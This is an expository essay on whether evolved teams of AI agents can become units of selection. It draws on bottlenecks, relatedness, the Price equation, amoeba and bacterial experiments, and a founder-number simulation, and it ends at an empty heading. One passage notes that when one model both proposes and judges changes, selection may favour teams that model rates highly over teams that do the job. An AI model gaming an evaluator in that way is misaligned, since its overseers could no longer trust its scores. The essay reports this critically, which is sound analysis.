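# Reproductive bottlenecks, shared learned components, and whether a group of AI agents can become one unit of selection

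## What it means for a group to be selected as one unit

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is something that varies, reproduces with inheritance, and leaves more or fewer offspring because of how it varies. A single bacterium or deer is one. Biologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether a group, such as a herd or a film of bacteria on a rock, can be one too. A similar question now arises for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task step by step. Agents often work in teams, and some researchers have begun to breed the teams.

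Suppose a team of ten agents fixes software bugs. One agent plans, several write code and the others test it. A program runs the team on a task, scores the result, makes altered copies of the whole team, then keeps the teams that score well and drops the rest. No agent gets a score of its own. The team might be a single unit of selection, as an animal's body is, or it might still be ten units that happen to be copied and dropped together.

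*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this. It keeps a pool of team designs, initially written by people. For each new task, a language model picks a few designs from the pool and alters them. A mutation changes one kind of part in one team, such as the prompts or the wiring between agents. A crossover keeps one parent team's whole communication plan and mixes the prompts, models and tools of both parents' agents. A language model scores how well each team did, the software subtracts a penalty for computing and time, and the best team goes into the pool for later tasks. On BBEH, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, the evolved teams got 58.7% right, compared with a best result of 48.2% for EvoAgent, an earlier method that evolves single agents. Some of that gap comes from letting different roles use different models, since with one fixed model the evolved teams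 reached at most 52.8%.

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved teams of simulated foragers in four ways, combining identical or differing members with selection on individuals or whole teams. The best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required. In such experiments, the experimenter chooses the level of selection. Biologists need a general test for what counts as a unit because nobody chooses that level in nature.

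### Three conditions for selection

The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

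The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. They don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. Resources don't have to be scarce either, since two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Variation doesn't have to be random, so a language model that deliberately edits a team after reading a log of what went wrong can still supply it.

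Researchers who study self-improving agents have arrived at much the same list. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, compares methods by how they introduce variations, what selection pressure they impose and how they retain gains. The survey also identifies a weakness that bacteria don't have, which is that when one model both proposes and judges the changes, the selection signal mostly reflects that model's own judgement. Some teams still reproduce more than others, but selection may favour teams that the model rates highly over teams that do the job.

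A single cell meets the conditions without any special arrangement. A mutation makes one bacterium differ from its neighbours, the bacterium passes the mutation to both daughter cells when it divides, and if the mutation makes them divide faster, it spreads.

For a group of cells, the difficulty is inheritance. Bacterial films differ from one another, and some last longer or shed more cells. But if each new film forms from cells that drift in from dozens of old ones, it will resemble the neighbourhood average rather than any one film, so a successful film leaves no films like itself. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, therefore treats inheritance between groups as something that has to evolve. In one of Michod's models, a gene appears that sets some cells aside early for reproduction, which gives them less time to pick up mutations. As the gene spreads, the heritability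 of group fitness (how closely offspring groups match their parents in reproductive success) rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1, and the share of cooperating cells rises from almost zero to over 90%.

The ten-agent team meets all three conditions because its breeder set it up so that copying the design copies every role and every link. A system can easily sound similar and still fail them. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a supervisor agent rebuild one team more than 100 times while the team wrote a fast program for a graphics chip. Each version differed from the last and inherited a shared store of files, so there was variation and inheritance of a sort. But there was no population of rival teams, so there was no differential reproduction among them. The researchers contrast their method with evolutionary search on this point.

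Their log also shows that inheritance through documents can be patchy. The fourth team found a way past a technical obstacle and recommended it in its own report. The next three teams did not follow the recommendation because it was not in the notes that all the teams shared. The supervisor then created an agent to gather scattered findings into one plan, and required every later team to read that plan.

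### Two senses of group selection

Biologists use "group selection" for two different processes. In an invented example that shows the difference, two films hold ten cells each. Some cells cooperate, meaning they secrete something that helps every cell in their film, though making it reduces their own reproduction. The rest benefit without making it.

| | Film A | Film B | Both films |
|---|---|---|---|
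| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Descendants per cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Descendants per non-cooperator | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators among the descendants | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Cooperators lose ground inside both films and gain ground overall, because film A puts out nearly twice as many cells. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s splits the change into two parts:

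Δq = Cov(W, q) / W̄ + E(W·Δq) / W̄

On the right-hand side, q is the share of cooperators in a film, Δq is the change in that share within the film, W is the average number of descendants per cell in the film, and W̄ is the average of W across films. The covariance term measures selection between films and is +9 percentage points. The other term measures selection within films and is −4 points. They add up to the five-point rise from 50% to 55%.

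The kind of group selection depends on what happens to the 80 descendants next. If they all mix and settle into new films at random, the films have affected their members' reproduction, but film A has no offspring. Biologists call this multilevel selection 1, or MLS1, and measure success by counting cells. If film A instead founds three new films that resemble it while film B founds one, the films themselves are reproducing. This is multilevel selection 2, or MLS2, where biologists count groups. The group is a unit of selection only in MLS2, because only then does it have offspring that can inherit anything from it.

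Even a positive covariance does not prove that a group is selected as one unit. Michod repeats an example from the biologist George Williams. If a population of deer is divided into herds at random, some herds will be faster than others merely because they happen to contain faster deer. Herd speed then varies and affects survival, although living in a herd makes no deer faster. Michod suggests asking how well a member would do if it left the group. A deer from a fast herd would do just as well alone, but a cell from an animal's body would usually die. The further a group has gone towards being an individual, the wider the gap between how well its members do inside it and how well they would do outside. The same test can be applied to teams of agents. A team might win only because it contains one strong model, which running that model alone would reveal, whereas an agent that only checks other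 agents' work is useless without them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates four questions that biologists have asked under the name "unit of selection": which thing meets the environment as a whole, which thing gets copied, which thing has adaptations, and which thing benefits in the long run. A film under MLS1 can meet the environment as a whole without getting copied. Requiring a unit to do both is stricter than some authors' definitions, but it suits the question of whether a group has become something like an organism.

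### How groups became organisms

Groups have become single units of selection several times in the history of life, in events that biologists call major evolutionary transitions. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) defines a transition as an event in which individuals that once lived independently come together, cooperate and form a higher-level individual. Bourke follows the biologist David Queller in dividing the transitions into two kinds.

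Fraternal transitions join relatives. Multicellular bodies began when daughter cells stayed attached to the cell that produced them. The cells in such a clump are genetically identical, so a cell that gives up reproduction to help the clump still passes on its genes through the others. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, as when one simple cell engulfed another and the two lineages went on reproducing together. This produced the eukaryotic cell, which makes up animals, plants and fungi. Neither partner could pass on its genes through the other, so the partnership depended on each supplying something the other lacked.

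Teams of agents include rough counterparts of both. Ten copies of one model resemble a clump of daughter cells. A team that mixes models from different companies, as some of the teams in the EvoMAS experiments could, is closer to the eukaryotic case. The likeness is loose because nothing so far shows that one copy of a model benefits when another is copied.

Biologists also disagree about which events count as major transitions. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), which brought the idea of major transitions to AI, includes cumulative human culture. *What are the major transitions?* (Herron, 2020) proposes removing human language and the genetic code from the list to make the category coherent. The dispute matters for AI because agents that pass text to one another look more like a culture than a body.

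Comparing agents with cells requires three more biological terms, all of which bear on how a group becomes a unit. A reproductive bottleneck is a stage at which only a few members of an old group, often a single cell, found a new one. The germline is the line of cells in a body that can give rise to the next generation, such as those that make eggs and sperm; all the other cells die with the body. Horizontal gene transfer is the passing of genes between living cells rather than from parent to offspring, and it is common in bacteria. In a simulation reported in *Emergence of self-reinforcing information bottlenecks in multilevel selection*, Smith, Laneuville and Guttenberg (2015) found that horizontal gene transfer makes it much easier for a narrow bottleneck to evolve.

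### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent has several parts, and an engineer or another agent can copy any one of them without the rest, whereas a bacterium copies nearly everything its daughters will inherit each time it divides.

| Part | What it is | Where it usually belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The numbers that a language model learned in its main training | Every agent that runs on the model |
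| Adapter | A small set of trained weights added to a fixed base model | One agent or role |
| Prompt | Standing written instructions | One agent |
| Memory | Records of earlier work that the agent can read back | One agent, or the team if shared |
| Skill files | Written procedures for particular kinds of task | One agent, sometimes many |
| Tools | Programs and services that the agent can call | Whichever agents have access |
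| Orchestration code | Code that decides which agent runs when and who receives whose output | The team |

Recent systems separate these parts. In *EvoTeam* (2026), the rules for handing work from one agent to the next stay with a particular team, while each agent's skills go with it to other teams. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) compares several ways for agents to improve, including two that change text. In one, the agents rewrite their own prompts and skills right after a session. In the other, a separate model drafts new skill documents, and the system adopts them only if they pass a test.

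In the ten-agent example, the breeder keeps or drops whole teams, so the team is a unit. But if crossover moves a good prompt into other teams, the prompt can go on spreading after its original team has gone. The prompt then varies, gets copied and does better or worse in its own right, which makes it a unit as well. Lewontin describes a similar case in biology, a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal kind, while any mould left with only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among particles favours the abnormal kind while selection among moulds opposes it.

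### Being selected and having a goal

People who worry about groups of AI agents usually worry that a group might come to pursue an aim of its own. A group is a collective agent in this sense if an observer can predict its joint behaviour well by treating it as one agent with one goal. This differs from being a unit of selection, which depends on copying, and a group can have either property without the other.

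The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a closely related mistake in biology, which it considers the most common one in reading models of group selection. The mistake is to assume that groups must have adaptations because selection acts on them. Its example of selection without new design is the peppered moth. Dark moths became more common when the environment changed, but they already existed, and no new mechanism appeared. A pool of agent teams can change in the same way. If the score penalizes compute use, teams that use little compute will fill the pool, even if they have no shared aim of saving compute.

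Groups that pursue one goal without being selected as one unit are also easy to find. In Cao and colleagues' work, a supervisor kept rebuilding a team whose one measurable goal was a faster program. You can predict much of what the team did by assuming it had that goal. But the team competed with no other team and left no rival lineages.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect groups to become units of selection and collective agents together, with major transitions producing agents at several scales at once. That may often be right, since groups that act coherently may also reproduce better. But this is a causal claim, and it needs two kinds of evidence. Finding out whether a team is a unit of selection requires tracing what gets copied and what makes some copies more numerous. A formal test of collective agency has to examine what the team does, because its ancestry can't establish whether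 it acts as one agent.

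## How founding a group from few members shifts selection to the group

A film of bacteria founded by a single cell, rather than by cells from dozens of older films, will resemble its parent film about as closely as a daughter cell resembles its parent cell. Most large organisms go through a reproductive bottleneck like this. A blue whale and a wheat plant, for example, each grow from one cell.

Having few founders affects a group in three ways. Its members are close relatives. Harmful mutations show effects that would be masked in a group with many founders. The group also develops from scratch, so a new trait can reach every cell. Biologists have worked out the effect on relatedness in the most detail.

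### Founder number and relatedness

If k unrelated cells found a group and multiply equally until the group is large, each founder's descendants make up 1/k of the group. Two random members therefore share a founder with probability 1/k, which is 100% for one founder, 50% for two and 1% for a hundred. If one founder's line outgrows the rest, the probability is higher because both members are more likely to come from that line.

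Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are than strangers to carry the same version of a gene. Cells that share a founder match exactly, apart from new mutations, while cells with different founders match as often as strangers do. So relatedness within the group is also 1/k. Ryan (2016), in *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction*, derives the same result and points out that only the number of founders matters, not the size of the parent group. Cutting the number of founders from 100 to 50 raises relatedness by one percentage point, but cutting it from two to one raises relatedness by 50 points.

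The same fraction, 1/k, of the variation lies between groups, and the rest lies within them. Let p be the share of cooperators in the whole population, and let each of a group's k founders be a random draw from it. The variance among all cells is p(1 − p), and the share of cooperators in a group, q, has variance p(1 − p)/k across groups. Every group has nearly the same mix of cells when there are a hundred founders, but with one founder each group is uniform and all the variation is between groups.

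### Selection at two levels

The Price equation splits the change in cooperation into selection between groups and selection within them, so it can show what founder number does to each. Suppose that cooperating costs a cell c offspring and yields b extra offspring, spread evenly over the cell's group. Each cell's average number of descendants is then W = w + (b − c)q, where w is the number in a group without cooperators. The two terms of the equation, before dividing by the population average W̄, are:

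Between groups: Cov(W, q) = (b − c) × p(1 − p)/k

Within groups: E(W·Δq) = −c × p(1 − p)(1 − 1/k)

They add up to p(1 − p)(b/k − c), so cooperation spreads if b/k is greater than c. Since relatedness r equals 1/k, this condition is the same as Hamilton's rule, rb > c, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Under this rule, a gene for helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

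With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the rule requires fewer than five founders. The table gives the strength of selection in units of p(1 − p).

| Founders | Relatedness | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Net effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
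| 100 | 0.01 | +0.04 | −0.99 | −0.95 |

When one cell founds a group, there is no selection within the group until new mutations arise, so a cell's genes can do better only if its group does better.

The calculation assumes the founders are unrelated. If they all come from one parent group whose members already have relatedness r₀, relatedness in the new group is 1/k + (1 − 1/k)r₀, so repeated bottlenecks raise it further. A line that passes through 32 founders every generation starts with a relatedness of about 0.03, but passes 0.5 after 22 generations if mutation is negligible and no cells arrive from outside. Even a fairly loose bottleneck can therefore produce high relatedness over many generations, provided each group has only one parent group.

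### Harmful mutations and new traits

Suppose one cell in ten in a parent group carries a mutation that stops it doing its job. If each new group has a hundred founders, about ten of them carry the mutation. All the new groups work slightly badly, so selection between them has little variation to act on. If each new group has one founder, nine groups in ten are free of the mutation and the tenth consists entirely of defective cells. That group will probably die, along with its copies of the mutation.

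Ryan describes a hypothesis that something similar happens in animal embryos with mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy and carry their own DNA. An egg holds about 100,000 copies of this DNA. During roughly the first ten divisions the cells multiply but the copies do not, which leaves about a hundred in each cell. With so few copies per cell, some cells get many damaged ones by chance while others get few, and selection among the cells can remove those with the most damage.

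But starting groups from few cells also makes chance more important. Bingham and Ratcliff (2024), in *A nonadaptive explanation for macroevolutionary patterns in the evolution of complex multicellularity*, argue that sorting cells into groups with bottlenecks greatly reduces the effective population size, which is roughly the number of cells whose genes have a real chance of lasting. This strengthens random drift, which is change in gene frequency due to luck. If a million cells live separately, any of them might leave descendants. If they live in a hundred groups and each new group starts from one cell, the next generation descends from at most a hundred cells. Selection works reliably only on fitness differences larger than about one divided by the effective population size. So although a bottleneck helps remove seriously harmful mutations, a mutation that lowers fitness by less than about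 1% can spread by luck in a population of a hundred such groups.

Bingham and Ratcliff suggest that this drift tends to expand the genomes of eukaryotes, which gives later evolution more material, but tends to remove genes from the genomes of bacteria. They hypothesize that this difference is why no bacterium has evolved a large body with many types of cell.

Third, a bottleneck affects how bodies develop. The biologists Lewis Wolpert and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2002 that cells can build a reliable pattern only if they all follow the same genetic rules. Jahan, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, illustrate the argument by imagining human bodies that form when diverse cells gather. A new mutation might end up in one person's liver and, in the next generation, in another's hypothalamus. To spread, it would have to be useful on average across all these places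 and all mixtures with cells that lack it. In a body that grows from one cell, it only has to be useful when every cell has it.

To test this, Jahan and colleagues used 30 lines of amoebae that had evolved separately from ten ancestral strains without going through their group stage, so selection had not adapted the lines to compete with each other inside a group. The researchers mixed each line half and half with its ancestor. The mixtures moved towards light as well as expected and made more spores than expected, which counts against the hypothesis. However, fewer cells both migrated and became spores. The third effect is therefore still supported more by argument than by experiment.

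### Amoebae and moulds with low relatedness

The evidence on relatedness is stronger, and much of it comes from the same species of amoeba, *Dictyostelium discoideum*. The amoebae live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 of them gather into a slug, which crawls towards light and then turns into a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die forming the stalk. Biologists call a strain a cheater if it puts less than its share of cells into the stalk and so gets more than its share of the spores.

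In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity*, Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues (2011) evolved the amoebae under very low relatedness. They founded 24 lines from one strain and put each through 31 rounds of feeding and spore formation. Every round began with a million thoroughly mixed spores, so a new mutant nearly always had neighbours without its mutation. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) later sequenced the lines and reported the outcome after about 290 generations in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. When mixed with the ancestor, 19 of the 24 lines cheated it. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a stalk and spores on their own, and in the worst line 69% could not.

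These clones probably spread by cheating rather than by being better at eating bacteria. Walker and colleagues looked at amoebae that had evolved without ever reaching the group stage, and found that clones unable to form spores hardly increased there.

The 2011 study also tested the opposite extreme by repeatedly refounding 90 lines, each time from a single cell picked at random, which stopped selection from removing most harmful mutations. According to ScienceBlog's *Cheating cells are destined to fail*, each line went through 70 of these bottlenecks, or about 90,000 cell divisions in all. Some lines became cheaters, but none lost the ability to form spores, which put an upper limit on how often mutations that destroy this ability arise. The researchers then calculated that if one amoeba multiplied until its descendants weighed as much as a blue whale, cheaters unable to form spores would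 make up only about 0.003% of the cells. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) reports that the same laboratory had found no such cheaters among more than 2,000 wild clones.

The whale figure is a calculation, and the 90 lines did not test whether cheaters spread when relatives live together. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) tested this directly in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*. They compared a variant of the mould *Neurospora crassa* that could fuse with other individuals to form mixed bodies with a variant that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse but fell in every line of the variant that could, and these lines ended up making about a third as many spores on average. Their cheaters invested less in the parts of the mould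 that don't reproduce, and competed better after fusing with non-cheaters.

### Why a bottleneck is not enough

The 90 amoeba lines went through repeated bottlenecks, but they were not evolving as units of selection. Each line left exactly one successor however well it was doing, so no line could outreproduce another. Groups with a bottleneck must still meet Lewontin's three conditions, although at first their surroundings may make this possible. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* gives the example of a pond where reeds act as scaffolds for films of cells. If cells from one film colonise an empty reed, the film has an offspring even though it has not evolved a way to reproduce.

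Even when groups meet all these conditions and have a bottleneck, they may not evolve anything that benefits the group at the expense of its cells. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) showed this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In still broth, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together as a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Some cells in the mat then mutate and stop making the glue. They no longer use resources to make it but still get the oxygen, and eventually the mat collapses.

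The researchers bred mats under two regimes. In both, a generation took nine days and a single glue-making type founded each new mat. Under the first, a mat could reproduce only through its cheaters, the cells that make no glue. It had to produce cheaters within six days, and their descendants had to make glue again within the next three. Under the second, the researchers discarded the cheaters and passed on only glue-making cells.

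Each regime had 15 populations of eight lines and ran for ten generations. When a line died out, a randomly chosen survivor from its population replaced it, so successful lines could multiply. In an earlier trial of the first regime without replacement, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation.

Lines in both regimes became better at leaving new mats. Under the second regime, the individual cells also improved, which was enough to explain the lines' improvement. Under the first regime, mats left more offspring mats while containing fewer cells. The improvement in these lines was modest (P = 0.039), but the researchers traced part of it to cells that had become faster and more reliable at switching between the two types, without growing any faster. In the fittest line, a fault in a DNA repair gene had turned a short repeated stretch of another gene into an on-off switch for the glue.

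Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this as the group's fitness separating from that of its cells. But they measured cell fitness as the number of cells in a mat after six days. Over many cycles, a cell in a line that keeps founding new mats can leave more descendants than a cell in a crowded mat that founds none. Ryan objects more generally to the idea that cells give up fitness for the group in such transitions, and argues that the cells' own genes benefit. Either way, both regimes had a bottleneck and selection between lines, but only the two-stage life cycle produced a trait that made sense at the level of the group.

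### Groups that do without one

A bottleneck isn't strictly necessary either. *Dictyostelium* slugs form when separate cells gather, but *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) gives an average relatedness of 0.98 among gathering cells in nature. Close relatives can end up together because they grew in the same patch of soil. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity*, researchers controlled how amoeba clones grew and dispersed, and found that the resulting high relatedness was enough to stop cheaters from spreading.

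Other organisms grow new bodies from pieces of old ones. Strawberry plants send out runners that take root, and each new plant starts from a shoot tip containing many cells. Many flatworms split in two and regrow the missing parts. A mutation can then stay in only some of a body's cells through many rounds of reproduction, so selection among cells has longer to act. Laboratory strains of one flatworm, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, have reproduced only by splitting for decades, and Howe and colleagues report that these strains seem to function as well as sexual ones. But most species that reproduce this way also reproduce sexually at times, as strawberries do when they set seed. Even an occasional single-cell stage makes the cells of a body genetically uniform again.

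When partners belong to different species, reducing the number of founders can't make them relatives. A mitochondrion and the cell around it descend from different ancestors, but their interests overlap because the same egg carries both into the next generation. *In the Light of Evolution (2011)* notes that the overlap is incomplete because mitochondria pass only through mothers. Selection on mitochondria therefore favours making daughters over sons.

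Still, Ryan's survey of living things suggests that relatedness from other sources isn't enough for complex bodies to evolve. Among eukaryotes, only lineages with a single-cell stage have bodies with both reproductive cells and several kinds of non-reproductive cell. This correlation rests on a small number of independent origins, so it can't show that the bottleneck made the complexity possible. But it fits with *Dictyostelium*, whose cells are very closely related yet live alone for most of their lives.

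Since groups can have some features of an organism and lack others, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being a reproducing collective as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith scores collectives on three scales:

- **Bottleneck (B):** how far the group narrows between generations.
- **Germline (G):** how far reproduction is restricted to some of the members.
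- **Integration (I):** how far the group works as a distinct whole with interdependent parts.

A honeybee colony scores high on all three. One queen lays almost all the eggs, and the workers have specialised jobs. Communal sweat bees share a nest but score low on all three, because every female can breed and none of them specialises. A flatworm that reproduces only by splitting scores low on B but high on I.

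Ryan connects the first two scales to the Price equation. A bottleneck leaves little variation for selection within the group to act on. A germline makes a cell's reproduction depend on where it is in the body, so a gene that makes the cell divide faster may not leave more copies in the next generation. The third scale, integration, is harder to connect to the equation because a division of labour usually evolves after selection has begun to act on groups. A high integration score may therefore be a result of being a unit of selection rather than a cause.

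### How a narrow bottleneck could evolve

The advantages of a bottleneck don't explain how a population gets one. Bottlenecks may have started for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* uses a mathematical model to argue that releasing single cells is often the best way to keep the parent group as large as possible. If larger groups survive or reproduce better, this alone would favour single-cell offspring.

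Ryan let founder number and cooperation evolve together in a simulation of 200 groups of 1,024 cells. Each cell inherits whether it cooperates and a preferred founder number, which can be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Groups with more cooperators grow larger and tend to leave more offspring groups, but defectors multiply faster than cooperators within a group. When a group reproduces, a randomly picked cell sets the founder number, and cells with similar preferences are more likely to become founders.

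Ryan first held the number of founders fixed. With 1,024 founders there was almost no cooperation. As the number came down, cooperation changed little until the middle of the range, where it suddenly became common. In very long runs, even groups with 128 founders could sustain it. They could do so because each group's founders all come from one parent in the simulation, so relatedness builds up from one generation to the next. If founders were unrelated, Hamilton's rule would require a single founder, because the payoffs amount to a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

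Ryan then let founder number evolve, starting from 128 founders and no cooperators. In a typical run, founder number fell to one while cooperation rose to nearly 100%, with a sharp change between 64 and 32 founders. The two traits reinforced each other because having fewer founders made cooperation advantageous, and cooperative groups grew larger and left more offspring groups that inherited the preference for few founders.

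Ryan also tracked the level at which selection was acting by dividing the size of the Price equation's between-group term by the two terms' combined size. In the worked example above, this share is 100% with one founder, 50% with five and about 4% with a hundred. In the simulation, it rose from low to high as the bottleneck narrowed.

Two of the simulation's assumptions make the change easier. First, every new group is restored to 1,024 cells immediately, so a group that starts from one cell isn't disadvantaged by being small. In nature, a lone cell may starve or be eaten before it has multiplied. Second, the runs start at 128 founders, because at much larger numbers a small reduction hardly changes relatedness, and drift overwhelms selection on founder number. Populations whose groups have very many founders might therefore take a long time to reach the range where the two traits reinforce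 each other. In Smith and colleagues' simulation, however, gene transfer between cells makes a narrow bottleneck easier to reach.

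## A simulation in which the bottleneck itself evolves

In Ryan's simulation, having fewer founders helped because it separated cooperators from defectors that multiplied faster. Smith and colleagues left defectors out. Cells in their model differ in which useful functions they carry, but a cell that has lost some functions multiplies no faster than one that has kept them all. A narrow bottleneck is still hard to evolve because, when communities have many founders, the functions gradually scatter among the cells until no cell could start a new community alone.

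### The rules

A cell in the model is a string of ten bits. Each bit records whether the cell carries one of ten functions, such as making a nutrient the whole community needs, so 1,024 types of cell are possible. Type 1111111111 is complete, meaning it has all ten functions, while type 1111100000 has only the first five. A community holds 100 cells, and there can be up to 100 communities.

New communities come from old ones in three steps:

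1. Founding. The program draws a cell at random from an existing community. Every cell carries a preferred founder number, which Smith and colleagues call sporesize, and the first cell drawn decides how many founders there will be. If its number is 20, the program draws 19 more.
2. Regrowth. The founders multiply until the new community has 100 cells.
3. Viability test. The community survives if at least one of its cells carries each function. One complete cell is enough, and so are ten cells with a different function each.

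Two other processes, mutation and transfer, change which functions the cells carry. Mutation removes each function with probability m and never restores any. Through transfer, which happens at rate h, a cell receives genes from a random cell in the same community, so it can regain a lost function unless every cell in the community has lost it.

The viability test resembles one in the stochastic corrector model, an older model of the origin of life described in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*. Several kinds of molecule multiply inside a compartment, which splits in two when it is full. Each molecule ends up in one half at random, and a half that lacks an essential kind can't reproduce. In both models, a group's survival depends on whether a random draw includes everything it needs. Smith and colleagues also make the size of the draw an inherited trait of the cells, so it can evolve.

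### How functions scatter

Smith and colleagues first ran the model for 5,000 generations with the founder number fixed, m set at 0.01 and transfer switched off. Survival fell in steps as the functions spread across more and more cell types.

A rough calculation shows that complete cells can easily disappear. Suppose 100 founders start each new community, and every cell has a 1% chance per generation of losing each function. Ignoring random drift and selection, a cell still has any given function after t generations with probability 0.99^t, and has all ten with probability 0.99^(10t). After 46 generations, only about one cell in a hundred is complete, but about 63 of the 100 still carry any given function, so the community easily passes the viability test. The test therefore does nothing to preserve complete cells as long as incomplete cells together supply all ten functions.

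Without transfer, these losses are permanent. All the descendants of an incomplete cell are incomplete, so once a community has no complete cells left, it can never have one again. The community then needs at least two types of cell to survive. If one of these types loses another function, the community may need three, and the number it needs can't fall again.

The next table illustrates why survival falls in steps. It gives the chance that the founders carry all ten functions between them if each function belongs to only one type of cell and all types are equally common. The founders are drawn at random from the parent community, and the same cell can be drawn more than once.

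| Founders | 1 type (complete) | 2 types | 3 types | 5 types | 10 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 62% | 4% | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 95% | 52% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 100% | >99.9% | 99.9% | 94% | 21% |
| 50 | 100% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 99.97% |

With ten founders, for example, splitting the functions between two types of cell makes almost no difference, but survival drops to 95% with three types and 52% with five. The table also shows that selection can hardly resist scattering with 20 founders, because communities that depend on three types fail only about once in a thousand attempts. With one founder, scattering can't begin, because a community that starts from an incomplete cell fails immediately.

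Geneticists call a similar process Muller's ratchet. In a population whose members never exchange genes, the cells with the fewest harmful mutations sometimes die out by chance, and nothing can recreate them. Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin (2013), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, simulated this in a population of 100,000 bacteria in which each mutation lowered fitness by 1%. The ratchet turned faster when the least-mutated group was smaller. It turned slowly at about 0.046 new mutations per genome per generation, where theory predicts about 1,000 cells in that group, and fast at 0.069, where the predicted number is about 100.

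Each mutation in that model harms the cell that carries it, so selection removes some of them. In Smith and colleagues' model, losing a function doesn't harm a cell while its neighbours still have it, so selection does less to slow the ratchet. Takeuchi and colleagues also found that gene transfer can stop Muller's ratchet by continually turning cells with more mutations back into cells with the fewest. Usually this works only if some cells still carry the intact gene.

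### Why a scattered community can't just use fewer founders

A fitness barrier is a range of intermediate states with lower survival that a population has to cross to reach a better state. The last column of the table shows one. Each of the ten functions is in ten cells, and every cell has exactly one function. A draw of 100 founders includes all ten functions 99.97% of the time. This falls to about 95% with 50 founders, 21% with 20, and 0.04% with ten. Fewer than ten founders can never carry all ten.

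So in this community a mutation that reduces the preferred founder number from 100 to 50 is slightly harmful, and one that reduces it to ten is almost always fatal. Yet a single founder would be enough if it were complete. The cells themselves must change, as well as the number of founders, for a population to get from many founders to one.

The barrier is lower if the cells have lost fewer functions. Suppose each function is in half the cells, independently of the others. Ten founders then carry all ten functions between them 99% of the time, five founders 73% of the time, and one founder about 0.1% of the time. If each function is in 90% of the cells, two founders carry all ten 90% of the time and one founder 35% of the time.

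On the other side of the barrier, a community that starts from one complete cell does fairly well. Suppose randomly chosen cells copy themselves until there are 100, and only the new copy can lose functions. With m at 0.01, a copy of a complete cell keeps all ten functions with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%. When C of n cells are complete, the next cell is complete with probability 0.904 × C/n, so the expected number of complete cells grows by a factor of 1 + 0.904/n with each new cell. Multiplying these factors for n = 1 to n = 99 gives 66.8, so on average about 67% of the finished community is complete.

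This community is certain to pass the viability test because the founder is still in it. If one of its cells, picked at random, then founds the next community alone, the new community will also survive about 67% of the time. This rate is lower than the 99.97% for a scattered community with 100 founders, but the single-founder line can maintain it indefinitely because every community that survives must have had a complete founder.

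Wide founding gets worse over time. A draw of 100 founders from 100 cells doesn't copy the parent community exactly, because some cells come up twice and others not at all. If only one cell still carries a function, the draw misses that cell with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. With ten functions at risk, survival collapses once each of them is in only a few cells:

| Cells carrying each function | Chance that 100 founders carry all ten |
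|---|---|
| 10 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 1% |

A single complete founder, at 67%, does better than 100 founders once only about three cells still carry each function. In the rough calculation, with 1% loss per generation, the average function reaches that point after about 350 generations. Luck would make some functions rare much sooner, and the failure of the worst communities would slow the decline. But the average community is down to its last complete cell after only 46 generations. So without transfer, communities are likely to have no complete cells left by the time a single founder would be an advantage.

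### What happened when founder number could evolve

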